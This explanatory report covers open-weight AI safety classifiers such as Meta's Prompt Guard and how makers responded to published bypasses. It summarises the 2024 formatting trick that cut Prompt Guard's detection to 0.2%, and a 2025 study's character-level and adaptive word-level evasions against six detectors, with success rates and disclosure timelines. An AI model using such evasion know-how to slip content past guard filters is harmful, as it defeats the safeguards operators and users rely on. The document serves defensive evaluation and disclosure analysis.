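# How Makers of Open Safety Classifiers Respond When Researchers Break Them

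## What an open safety classifier does and what it means to break one

A guard model is a classifier that labels the input or output of another AI system as acceptable or not. Companies that build chatbots, search assistants and automated agents on large language models use guard models as filters because the main model's safety training does not stop every harmful request. Several makers, including Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA, publish guard models with open weights, so anyone may download, run and inspect them, and the maker cannot recall the copies. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found ways past these filters. Each time, the maker has to decide whether to repair the model and how to get the repair to people who already use it.

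A guard model can screen the main model's input, its output, or both. The input may be the user's prompt, or a web page or email that the application has fetched, and the application forwards or blocks it after the guard has screened it. The output is the main model's answer, which the guard screens before the user gets it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Meta model that does both jobs with the same weights and needs only a differently worded instruction for each. Screening the prompt avoids running the larger model on blocked requests, but the guard can assess only the request. Screening the answer lets the guard assess the text that might do the harm, but it adds delay. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for an answer only once the whole answer exists, so an application that displays text as the model writes it has already shown the answer by then.

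### From text to a verdict

The guard first turns the text into a number. Llama Guard is itself a language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the AI's. Its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by the codes of the categories concerned. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word before it writes one, and Inan and colleagues use the probability of that first word as the score. Prompt Guard, a much smaller Meta model from July 2024, takes a string of text without any written instruction and returns a score for each of its labels. In the documentation for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting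 scores 0.001 and a crude attempt to override instructions scores 1.000.

A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. If a developer sets it at 0.5, the application blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates two ways of assessing a detector: how reliably attacks score higher than harmless prompts, and how good the allow-or-block decisions are once the operator caps the share of harmless prompts that may be blocked. A detector can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Some developers have no threshold to adjust. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a common interface for many guard models, explains on its *Llama Guard* page that its software looks for the word "unsafe" in the generated text and returns no score.

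The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three open detectors, including both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with each threshold set so that about 1% of the harmless prompts in a public test set would exceed it. The thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and the detectors still missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the same set. Biswas stresses that the missed attacks scored as almost certainly harmless. This is partly because of the set-up, since any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 must score below 0.004. Still, an operator who lowered the threshold further to catch those attacks would also have to block more harmless prompts.

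### Two kinds of guard model

Llama Guard is a content classifier, which checks text for forbidden subject matter. Its first version covered six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, and the planning of crimes. Prompt Guard is a prompt-attack detector, a guard model that checks for attempts to override instructions, whatever their subject. These attempts take two main forms. A prompt injection is text from a user or third party that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

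The model card for the first version, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), gave the two forms separate labels. It advised developers to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users need some freedom in how they talk to an application, and to check fetched web pages for both forms, because a web page should not contain commands to an AI.

Suppose a web page contains a sentence asking any AI assistant to recommend one product over all others. This is a prompt injection, but a content classifier isn't meant to flag it because nothing in it is violent or illegal. A content classifier should catch a plainly worded request for help with a weapon, while a prompt-attack detector may let it through because the request doesn't try to override any instructions. Neither model has failed in these cases, so anyone who reports that a guard passed something bad has to show that the guard's maker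 built it to flag that kind of thing.

In practice the border is less clear than the labels suggest. When Biswas hid instructions in ordinary documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of those that inserted scams or misinformation and 69% of those that only redirected the main model's task. The detector seems to react to harmful wording at least as much as to the presence of a stray command. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran Llama Guard 3-1B and Prompt Guard 2 on the same set of injections, and the models caught 42% and 37% of them, respectively. Llama Guard's result is unsurprising given its purpose. Shire and Kim put Prompt Guard 2 in the same "broad-safety" group, but Meta trained it on prompt attacks, so 37% is a weak result for it.

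### Measuring a guard, and breaking it

Two figures describe a guard model's everyday performance. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either.

Both figures also depend on the test material. Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard detected 99.9% of jailbreaks with 0.4% false positives on data from the same sources as its training set. On an unfamiliar set of jailbreaks the figures were 97.5% and 3.9%, and on a set of hard injections hidden in documents they were 71.4% and 1.0%. The choice of harmless text matters just as much. The benchmarks on Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page put the false positive rate at 2.8% on one collection and 12.6% on another. The two rates can also rise together, so a maker's announcement of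 better detection means little without the false positive rate. In an extreme case, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a general-purpose Llama model as the judge and tried four wordings of the instruction. Detection of injections in documents ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9%.

A bypass is a method that makes a guard model pass content its maker built it to flag. Researchers usually take known attacks, alter them, and report the attack success rate, which here means the share of altered attacks that the guard labels harmless. If 80 of 100 altered attacks get through, the attack success rate is 80% and the detection rate on those attacks is 20%. Other authors, including Biswas, use "attack success rate" for the share of attacks that the main model obeys.

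How the attacker chose the alteration also matters. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. Shire and Kim tested only static attackers, who draw from a fixed collection and get no feedback from the detector, so we can learn little from their figures about an opponent who keeps trying until something passes. Attackers can also use what they have learned from one model to attack another, which is called transfer. This is why a flaw in a freely downloadable guard can worry people who run a different one.

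### When the guard passes an attack and the main model refuses it

An attack that passes the guard must still get the main model to comply, and that model may refuse, misread the altered text or carry on with its original task. The chance that an attack does harm is therefore the chance that it passes the guard multiplied by the chance that the main model obeys it once it has passed. Meta defended Prompt Guard when releasing it by arguing that an attack must beat both models, and that the elaborate prompts that defeat a main model's safety training tend to be easier for Prompt Guard to spot. The argument is sound for prompts that people wrote with only the main model in mind, but an adaptive attacker tries to beat both models at once.

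Biswas tested how often injections work on the main model by running about 210 of them against two small open models that had no other protection. About two in five worked. Among those that a detector had missed, between 38% and 44% worked, depending on the detector and the target, so more than half of the missed injections failed. But injections that the two larger detectors had caught worked about as often as the ones they missed, so these detectors were not missing only the weaker injections. Of the injections that did work, those two detectors had missed between 53% and 68%. These figures would differ for other main models, and they cannot be measured by testing a detector alone.

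### Why an operator may not notice

A bypass may barely change the figures an operator watches. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts in a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 999 harmless prompts, for a total of 1,089 flags. If a bypass then spreads among the attackers and detection falls to 10%, the guard catches 10 attacks, but the total falls only to 1,009.

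| Invented example, one day | Before the bypass | After the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 10 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| All alarms | 1,089 | 1,009 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 8.3% | 1.0% |

Nine times as many attacks now get through, but the number of alarms has dropped by only about 7%. A day with 7% less traffic would produce the same drop. The example assumes that every attacker adopts the bypass at once; if only half of them do, the number of alarms falls only to 1,049.

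The cause is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real, which statisticians call precision, is then

*d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, harmless traffic accounts for most of the denominator, so *d* hardly affects the number of alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined an installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real.

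Results for current detectors are much like those in the invented example. Shire and Kim calculate that their best detector's precision falls from 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector that ranks cases quite well still gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks make up 2% of the cases.

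An operator whose staff examined every alarm would see confirmed attacks fall from 90 a day to 10. But the staff would also have to clear 999 false alarms a day, and Axelsson expected a security officer in that position to learn to ignore all the alarms. Running a fixed set of old attacks through the guard every week would reveal the bypass only if the set included the new alteration. Most operators will learn of a bypass from someone else, so it matters who is able to look for one.

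### What open weights change

Anyone, whether researcher or attacker, can search a private copy of an open-weight guard for flaws without the maker seeing what they do. They can run as many texts through it as their hardware allows, read the exact score each time, and work out from the parameters what raises or lowers the score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that knowing a model's weights and architecture makes more powerful attacks possible. Meta warned in Prompt Guard's model card that the model "is not immune to adaptive attacks" because its release lets attackers build prompts against it. The first bypass was published that same summer. Developers can use the same access to test the guard before relying on it, and people disagree about whether publishing the results helps defenders more than attackers.

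A hosted filter is a guard model that runs on its maker's servers. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, so outsiders can probe it too. But the owner of a hosted filter can see their queries, limit the number, and look for suspicious ones, although NIST cautions that motivated attackers with enough resources get around such measures.

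The bigger difference comes after somebody finds a flaw, because the owner of a hosted filter can change the model for all users at once. OpenAI says it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its hosted service, and warns developers who set their own thresholds that they may have to recalibrate them. Users therefore receive repairs without doing anything, but they may also receive changes they did not want. OpenAI also announced a content classifier with open weights in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, and upgrading its own servers will not alter the copies of that model on other people's machines.

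Prompt Guard shows how long old copies can last. The licence on Meta's download page, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lets users copy, modify and redistribute the weights, which Meta supplies "as is". Meta can end the agreement if a user breaches it, but the licence gives it no general right to withdraw a faulty version. Meta now tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, yet the old model's page still showed 4,494,080 downloads in November 2025 or later. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but it suggests that many systems were still fetching the old version.

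### The replies open to a maker

A researcher who finds a bypass can publish it immediately or choose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and agreeing on when to publish. Prompt Guard's page lists channels for both, including a public issue tracker, where attackers can read a report as soon as it is posted, and Meta's address for security bugs. The maker of an open-weight guard can then respond in five ways.

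- A code fix repairs the software around the guard model, for instance the step that prepares text for it, and leaves the weights unchanged. It is quick and needs no new training. It protects developers who use the maker's software and update it, and does nothing for those who load the weights into software of their own.
- A retrained release is a new version with new weights, which users must choose to install. Developers who fine-tuned the old version have to repeat that work. Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 a drop-in replacement for its predecessor, but the new models no longer have the separate "injection" label, so an application that relied on it needs changes.
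- Changed documentation leaves the software and the weights as they are and tells users about the weakness, or narrows the description of what the model is for. It helps those who read it and have another defence to add.
- The maker may close the report without action, on the ground that the behaviour is already known, lies outside the model's purpose or is not a security flaw.
- The maker may stay silent. An outsider then cannot tell whether anybody read the report, or whether the next version will contain a repair that nobody announces.

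Retraining a classifier can fix less than its maker intends. Shire and Kim tried to stop two detectors from blocking harmless prompts about computer security by adding 419 such prompts, written for the purpose, to the training data. In the stronger detector, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar hand-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The experiment dealt with false alarms, and missed attacks may not respond the same way. But a maker who retrains on the examples in a published bypass also risks releasing a version that catches those examples and still misses the next variation on them.

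## 2023 to August 2024: the first releases and the Prompt Guard fix

Two early open guard models came out in late 2023. Protect AI, which makes security software for machine learning, published a prompt-injection detector in November and later replaced it with a second version. Meta published Llama Guard in December but had no comparable detector for prompt attacks until it released Prompt Guard in July 2024. A security company broke Prompt Guard within a week of its release.

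### What Protect AI and Meta promised

Protect AI also published LLM Guard, a toolkit that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. In an undated post about a newly published attack that hid instructions from human readers, Protect AI wrote that it had started extending the toolkit "as soon as we learned" of the danger. The company also tried the attack on OpenAI's hosted service. One variant still worked, but another no longer did, and Protect AI inferred that OpenAI had patched it. OpenAI's customers got that partial fix automatically, whereas LLM Guard users would have had to install a newer version.

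Meta launched Llama Guard as part of Purple Llama, a project for open safety tools. The other parts were CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models, and a 27-page guide to responsible use. Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers, presumably so a small company could deploy a language model responsibly without first building its own filters.

In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Simon Willison (2023), the programmer who named prompt injection, was disappointed that Meta's launch material mentioned it only once, in the guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That description fits a jailbreak better. A developer who believed it might expect Llama Guard, a content classifier, to stop injections that Meta had not built it to catch.

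Prompt Guard filled this gap about seven and a half months later. In its model card, Meta offered developers a way to "significantly reduce prompt attack risk" while still controlling which texts count as malicious. Meta called the model a starting point and recommended that developers fine-tune it on their own application's data and use it alongside other protections.

Meta made Prompt Guard small so that an application could run it before every call to the main model. The "86M" in its full name refers to the 86 million parameters of the core network, and another 192 million parameters represent words. Developers can run and fine-tune it without a graphics processor. Meta built it on mDeBERTa, a multilingual model from Microsoft, and found that this considerably improved its detection of attacks in languages other than English. On Meta's set of unfamiliar English jailbreaks, Prompt Guard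 had a detection rate of 97.5% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. On a machine-translated version of the set, the detection rate was 91.5% and the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

Meta suggested three uses for the model. Developers could run it as it was, which Meta considered appropriate in high-risk settings where they needed protection immediately and could tolerate some false alarms. They could use its scores to decide which inputs staff should examine first to find new threats. Or they could fine-tune it, which Meta expected to produce very high precision and recall.

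Some of these uses are more exposed to a bypass than others. An application that runs the model without modification accepts the altered attacks. When staff use the scores to find new threats, an attack that uses a new bypass gets a low score and is ranked near the bottom. Fine-tuning might help, but only if the developer's training data included the alteration.

### What Meta conceded, and why it recommended the model anyway

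Meta listed two limitations. The first was adaptive attacks, since attackers might use "adversarial attack recipes" against the open model. The second was that a single model can't capture every prompt attack, because the same sentence may be harmless in one application and malicious in another. In its notes on the test results, Meta added that new attack variants would appear over time and that its figures would not precisely match real traffic.

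Despite all this, Meta wrote that it had typically found the model worth deploying. It argued that an attack must defeat both the guard and the main model. It also argued that less motivated attackers fall back on common phrases that are easy to detect, so the model helps with familiar attack patterns and with people who keep trying.

The case for deploying Prompt Guard was good as long as few attackers used a working bypass. If the guard catches 97.5% of ordinary attacks and almost none of the altered ones, it catches about 88% of all attacks when 10% of them use a bypass, and about 49% when half do. It is plausible that few attackers will use a bypass when doing so takes skill, but much less plausible when anybody can copy one.

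### Where users could report a flaw

Meta put its reporting addresses in the acceptable use policy for the whole Llama 3.1 family, which it reproduced on Prompt Guard's download page. Meta gave four of them:

- a public issue tracker on GitHub for "issues with the model";
- a page run by its security programme for "bugs and security concerns";
- a feedback form for risky content that a model generates;
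- an email address for violations of the policy.

None of these reporting channels was specific to guard models. The feedback form suits chat models, which can produce dangerous text, but Prompt Guard produces only scores. Someone who found that Prompt Guard missed a whole class of attacks could reasonably report this as either a model issue or a security concern, and Meta did not say which to choose.

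The policy also requires developers to tell their end users about "any known dangers" of an AI system, but the licence does not commit Meta to telling developers about known flaws in Prompt Guard. Meta asked people for their name, affiliation and country before letting them download the model, so it had some information about who had taken copies from its own page. It would have had none about people who got the weights from someone else.

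### The last week of July 2024

Meta released Prompt Guard on 23 July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 language models. A file on the download page has a 15 July timestamp in its name, so Meta had probably finished the model at least a week earlier.

Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, found a flaw in Prompt Guard within days of its release. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that the company told Meta and opened an issue in the public GitHub tracker during the week of the release, so by 28 July at the latest. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the company, published the finding on its blog on 29 July. A trivial formatting change cut Prompt Guard's detection rate on 450 malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%.

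The lower figure reflects one catch in 450 prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts is unlikely to be above about 1.2%. Prompt Guard caught one of the 433 injections and none of the 17 jailbreaks, though 17 jailbreaks are too few for a precise estimate.

Meta's own detection rate for hard injections hidden in documents was 71.4%, so the 100% score suggests that the 450 prompts were mostly blunt attacks that were easy for Prompt Guard to detect. The test also didn't measure false alarms, because all the prompts were attacks and a detector that flagged every text would have scored 100% too. Neither point excuses the model's failure, because a detector should be able to catch easy prompts even after a small change.

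Robust Intelligence reported the flaw both privately and publicly, and the public report largely cancelled the benefit of the private one, because anyone who followed Meta's issue tracker could learn of the flaw in the same week as Meta. The blog post came six days after the release, which was too soon for Meta to have retrained and tested a classifier. Six days might have been enough for a code fix, but Meta didn't have one ready. However, very few applications can have depended on a six-day-old model. If Robust Intelligence had waited three months, Meta could have had a repair in place, but more developers would have adopted the model without knowing about the weakness.

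SC Media reported, based on Robust Intelligence's blog post, that Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Meta's first reply is known only from Robust Intelligence's account, but a fix did follow.

### Who wrote the fix, and when

The fix appeared in llama-recipes, Meta's package of example programs and helper functions for developers who work with Llama models. The fix is a preprocessing step that cleans a text before the classifier scores it. It changed only code and left the classifier's weights the same.

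Safety's *Llama-recipes*, a copy of the package's changelog kept by a company that scans Python software for vulnerabilities, credits the change to a GitHub user called cynikolai. The change's title begins "Add preprocessor to patch PromptGuard scores". The same user also filled in a missing sentence in the Prompt Guard tutorial and is one of six users whom the changelog credits with the package's Llama 3.1 update. This user therefore very likely belonged to the Meta team that released the model.

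The changelog has no date for the Prompt Guard fix, but GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in the order people open them, so the fix's number gives a rough date. The fix is number 636. The package's update for Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July, is number 603, and its update for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in late September, is number 677. If the numbers rose at a steady pace, cynikolai proposed the fix around 20 August, about three weeks after the blog post, though the real date could easily be a week or two earlier or later.

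Developers who took code straight from the repository could use the fix as soon as Meta accepted it. Those who installed numbered versions of the package had to wait for version 0.0.4, which came out with Llama 3.2, about eight weeks after Robust Intelligence published the flaw.

Meta did little to draw attention to the repair. Safety's copy of the changelog lists the Prompt Guard change under "New and updated recipes", not under the heading for miscellaneous fixes. The entry's title contains the word "patch", but Meta didn't describe the flaw there as a security problem or urge anyone to update. The fix was also in a different repository from the one where Robust Intelligence had opened its issue, so a developer who had read only the issue might not find it without a link.

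The fix also works for developers who had fine-tuned their own copy of Prompt Guard, because it changes the text rather than the model. But the cleaning step reverses only the alterations it was written for, so an attacker who finds a different one can mislead the model as easily as before. The step may also alter harmless text and so change the false positive rate. The changelog entry gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for the repaired version. There is no public figure to compare with the 0.2%, so developers can't tell from published results how much of the lost detection the fix restored.

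### Which users the fix reached

At least one other project, DragonHPC, adopted the fix. DragonHPC is open-source software for running Python programs across many computers, and it includes its own wrapper around Prompt Guard. The wrapper's documentation, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, lists a function that cleans text before classification and describes it as a hotfix for a known way to bypass the model. Several of the wrapper's functions have the same names as functions in Meta's sample code, with nearly identical explanations, so the developers evidently built on Meta's work.

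The wrapper cleans text by default, which is sensible, but the documentation could lead a developer to turn the step off by mistake. DragonHPC describes the option, "preprocess", as controlling "input-length preprocessing", which sounds relevant only to long texts. A developer who handles short messages might disable it to save a little time and bring back the bypass. DragonHPC also has its own copy of the step, so if Meta improved the original, DragonHPC's users would benefit only after somebody copied the improvement across.

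A developer who calls the model directly gets no cleaning, and the sample code in Meta's *Model Card*, as copied to Hugging Face by another user, calls it directly. The simplest example loads Prompt Guard and passes it a sentence. A longer one defines functions for scoring jailbreaks and injections separately. Neither cleans the text first. Anyone who copied this code into an application in July 2024 would have had an unprotected model, even after the fix came out, unless they noticed the fix and changed their own code.

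Some of Meta's own software worked the same way. An early version of Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on Llama models, passed the latest message straight to Prompt Guard and, by default, blocked it if the jailbreak score was above 0.9. This version survives in an undated copy on another organisation's server and may be older than the fix, so it isn't evidence that Meta forgot to update its toolkit. But it does suggest how people write such code when they aren't thinking about a particular bypass. This version also doesn't split long texts, although Meta recommended doing so in the model card.

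Developers who rent the model from a cloud provider are in a similar position. Microsoft offers Prompt Guard in its Azure catalogue, where the sample request sends a piece of text and gets back a label. The catalogue entry doesn't mention Microsoft cleaning the text on its own servers before the model scores it. If Microsoft doesn't, each customer has to clean the text before sending it.

The model card did give readers a way to find the fix, through its links to a Prompt Guard tutorial and to helper functions for running the model. On 8 May 2025, nine months after the fix, *Fixing tutorial links* (betodepaola, 2025) proposed a correction to two lines of the model's page. Hugging Face identifies the account that posted the proposal as part of Meta's Llama organisation. The proposal could not be merged because it conflicted with other changes. Somebody may already have corrected the same lines,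 and the proposal does not show how long the links had been out of date.

Meta could have tried to put the cleaning step into the files, downloaded with the weights, that control how software prepares text for the model. The change would then have reached everyone who downloaded a new copy, including those who call the model directly. But it may not have been possible to express the step in those files, and people with old copies would still have missed it. Retraining would have been more thorough, but developers had to wait until Prompt Guard 2 for a retrained model.

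### Whether the model card had already covered this

The episode can be read as confirming the model card. Meta had written that adaptive attacks would work, that new variants would appear and that developers should add other protections. Robust Intelligence then found an attack that worked. A developer who had followed Meta's advice would have lost one of several layers of protection and would have had little reason to claim that Meta had misled them.

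Meta's warning was genuine, but it had a different sort of attacker in mind. It described people who use adversarial recipes to construct attacks, and it connected the danger to the model's open release, which suggests an attacker with the weights, some expertise and some time. Robust Intelligence had all three, but the change it found was so trivial that readers of its blog post could apply it without any of them. The same change would also have worked against a hosted copy of the same weights, provided the host did not clean the text. Open weights may have helped people find the flaw sooner, but they did not cause it.

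This also weakens Meta's case for deploying the model. Meta had relied on casual attackers reusing familiar phrases and failing, even though determined ones would get through. Once a bypass that takes no skill is public, casual attackers need to know little more than that it exists. The share of attacks that use it can then rise quickly, lowering the overall detection rate. Prompt Guard still had some use after 29 July, because many casual attackers will never read a security blog.

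A reader of the card also could not have guessed the size of the failure. The lowest detection rate Meta had published was the 71.4% on hard injections. A careful developer would have concluded that unfamiliar attacks might lower the detection rate by a few points, or perhaps thirty. The card had no figure for attacks altered to get past the model. "Not immune" could describe a model that misses one altered attack in ten or one that misses 449 out of 450, and a developer deciding how much other protection to buy would choose quite differently in those two cases.

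### Whether Meta had tested enough

Priyanshu concluded that companies adopting new safety tools need "comprehensive validation" of them, even when the tools come from reputable sources. The same expectation could reasonably apply to the maker.

Meta reported Prompt Guard's results on five datasets, which differed in where the attacks came from, what language they were in and whether they were hidden inside a document. It had also attacked earlier versions of the model and added what it learned to the training data. It did not describe changing the form of attacks the model already caught and measuring how many it still caught.

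Such a test would have needed only a list of simple alterations and an afternoon or so of work. Meta already had the attacks, and the model is small enough to process thousands of them on an ordinary computer. The general idea was not new, since spammers had been disguising words to get past email filters for decades. If a cleaning step could fix the problem a few weeks after the report, Meta could have shipped one with the model.

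The main objection to this reading is that it relies on hindsight. There are many simple ways to alter a text, and once somebody finds one that works, it looks like the obvious one to have tried. Meta may have tried dozens of others that Prompt Guard handled well. Robust Intelligence's speed is weaker evidence of an easy search than it seems, because many people probably examined the model in its first week, and only those who found a flaw had something to publish.

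It is unclear from the model card whether Meta tested some alterations and missed this one, through bad luck or too narrow a test, or skipped the whole category. Either way, Meta released a security tool without publishing how well it performs against an attacker who makes a minimal effort to evade it. That seems a fair criticism, even given the general warning about adaptive attacks. It is a narrower criticism than saying that Meta should have withheld the model. Prompt Guard still caught unaltered attacks, so a developer with no other detector was better off with it, as long as they knew how easily it failed.

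### A hazard with no reported harm

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and sorts them by whether anyone has come to harm. Its entry on the Prompt Guard flaw, *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), reports no actual harm and classifies the flaw as a hazard, the monitor's term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

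The classification is limited evidence of the risk. The OECD marks the reasoning behind it as AI-generated and states that the monitor does not represent its official views. The entry draws on five news articles about the flaw, which the monitor labelled inconsistently. It labelled four as describing a hazard and the fifth as describing an incident, on the ground that the failure of a security tool was itself a harm. All five articles concern the same finding by Robust Intelligence, so they are not independent evidence.

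The lack of reported harm is better evidence that none occurred for the first weeks than for the later period. Hardly anyone can have been relying on Prompt Guard alone at the end of July 2024. Exposure grew afterwards as developers kept downloading weights that the fix had not changed. Attacks from that later period would be hard to trace, because an operator who discovers that the main model has misbehaved may have no reason to suspect the filter in front of it.

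## 2024 to April 2025: one research group reports to five makers

Robust Intelligence had broken Prompt Guard with one alteration. In April 2025, a larger study by Hackett, Birch and colleagues, *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested twenty kinds of alteration on Prompt Guard and five other detectors. The researchers got altered attacks past products from Microsoft, Meta, Protect AI, NVIDIA and Vijil, which publishes an open detector for prompt injections. They told all five makers before the paper came out.

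Four of the five researchers worked for both Lancaster University and Mindgard, a security company that started at the university in 2022. *Mindgard reveals vulnerabilities in Azure AI content safety* (Knowles, 2024) describes the company's main product as an automated platform for testing the security of AI systems. By mid-2026 Mindgard also had a tool specifically for testing guard models, according to SecurityBrief US. It therefore gains customers when companies distrust their filters, but it published the altered prompts next to the originals, so the makers and anyone else can check its results.

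### What the researchers measured

Five of the six detectors have open weights, and the researchers could read the exact score each one gave. The sixth, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, is a hosted filter that returns only a verdict. The test attacks were 476 prompt injections from one public collection and 78 jailbreaks from another.

Twelve of the alterations were character-level, meaning they changed how the text is written, and needed no feedback from the detector. The other eight were adaptive word-level attacks, in which software changes words while trying to preserve the meaning, and keeps adjusting the prompt based on the detector's response.

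The researchers tested NVIDIA's detector only on jailbreaks, because it is built to catch nothing else. They tested the second version of Protect AI's detector only on injections, because Protect AI says it did not train that model to detect jailbreaks. The table gives the average attack success rate for each class of alteration.

| Detector | Character-level, injections | Character-level, jailbreaks | Word-level, injections | Word-level, jailbreaks |
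|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 60.15% | 62.91% | 12.98% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 73.08% | 2.76% | 12.66% |
| Protect AI, first version | 77.32% | 51.39% | 95.18% | 24.36% |
| Protect AI, second version | 20.26% | not tested | 67.87% | not tested |
| NVIDIA NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | not tested | 72.54% | not tested | 65.22% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 91.67% | 14.76% | 35.58% |

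These rates include attacks that a detector would have missed anyway. Prompt Shield flagged only 58.92% of the unaltered injections, so about 41 of the 72 points in its first column come from injections it already missed. The 41 is approximate because the published detection rates for unaltered injections match whole numbers of prompts out of 650, not 476. Those rates probably come from the collection before the researchers removed the jailbreaks.

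Keeping the weights private did little to protect Microsoft's classifier against character-level changes. Its rate on injections is within two points of Meta's, which makes sense because an attacker can make these changes without knowing anything about the model.

Meta's 2.76% against word-level changes, which looks like the best result in the table, may be partly due to how the researchers counted detections. They counted either of Prompt Guard's two labels, although Meta had advised against using the injection label on users' messages. The test set contained only attacks, so the figures don't show how many false alarms this broader count would cause.

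The averages also make the detectors look stronger than they are, since an attacker can pick the best method. One of the character-level methods got every attack past every detector, while the weakest succeeded on 26.82% of injections and 7.95% of jailbreaks. In *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, its summary of the study, Mindgard attributes the success of the best methods to the step that prepares text for the classifier. If that is right, fixing that step's code might help, but retraining the classifier alone would not.

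The researchers placed each guard in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but the success rates do not depend on whether the model obeyed the attacks that got past the guard. They argue that language models can still read and act on altered text. This is surely true when the changes are light, but less certain when they are heavier and the model is small.

### When each maker heard

Hackett and colleagues wrote that they made their first disclosures in February 2024 and their last in April 2025. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the company discovered the weakness on 20 February 2024 but did not report anything to Microsoft until 4 March. That report concerned Microsoft's text moderation, a hosted classifier for content such as hate speech and violence, which was not among the six detectors in the 2025 study. Mindgard sent its report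 on Prompt Shield in June.

Mindgard also published short notices about most of the products. The two about Microsoft are *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024) and *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024). Notices about the open detectors followed a year later, in *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025) and *Vijil Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025). The only date for NVIDIA is the "date reported" in AVID's *Nvidia NemoGuard Jailbreak Detect Guardrail Evasion* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI flaws. This is presumably the day Mindgard told NVIDIA, since Mindgard reported to Meta on the same day.

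| Maker and product | Reported to maker | Public notice | Days between | Known reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, text moderation | 4 March 2024 | 18 June 2024 | 106 | Acknowledged 7 March 2024; mitigations by October 2024 |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shield | 6 June 2024 | 24 June 2024 | 18 | Acknowledged; mitigations by October 2024 |
| Meta, Prompt Guard | 11 March 2025 | 13 March 2025 | 2 | Agreed to publication |
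| NVIDIA, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | 11 March 2025 | no date found | unknown | Acknowledged; agreed to publication |
| Protect AI, both versions | 12 March 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 19 | Agreed to publication |
| Vijil, Prompt Injection | 14 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 | 14 | Agreed to publication |

The February 2024 date most likely refers to the discovery, or is a mistake for early March. It can't be when the makers of most of these detectors heard about the weaknesses, because Protect AI's second version, Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's detector did not exist yet. Even Prompt Shield had a different name until it entered public preview in March 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. The April 2025 end date is more plausible, since there could have been a final exchange with a maker between Mindgard's last notice on 31 March and 15 April, when Hackett and colleagues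 posted the first version of the paper, according to its submission history.

Two days gave Meta very little time. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* mentions a 90-day deadline in one place and publication 30 days after the first report in another, and all three dated notices from March 2025 gave makers less time than either. The policy is undated, though, so Mindgard may have written it afterwards.

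The notices state that Mindgard could "fully evade, or greatly degrade" each classifier, but they don't describe how. Hackread's *Azure AI Vulnerabilities Allowed Attacks to Bypass Moderation Safeguards* reported a similar delay with Microsoft: the notices appeared in June 2024, but Mindgard didn't share the details until a blog post that autumn. If the methods used on the open detectors also stayed private until the paper, their makers had 32 to 35 days to respond. Meta's 2024 code fix had taken about three weeks, so a month was probably enough for that kind of repair, but it was short for retraining a model, testing it and getting users to install it.

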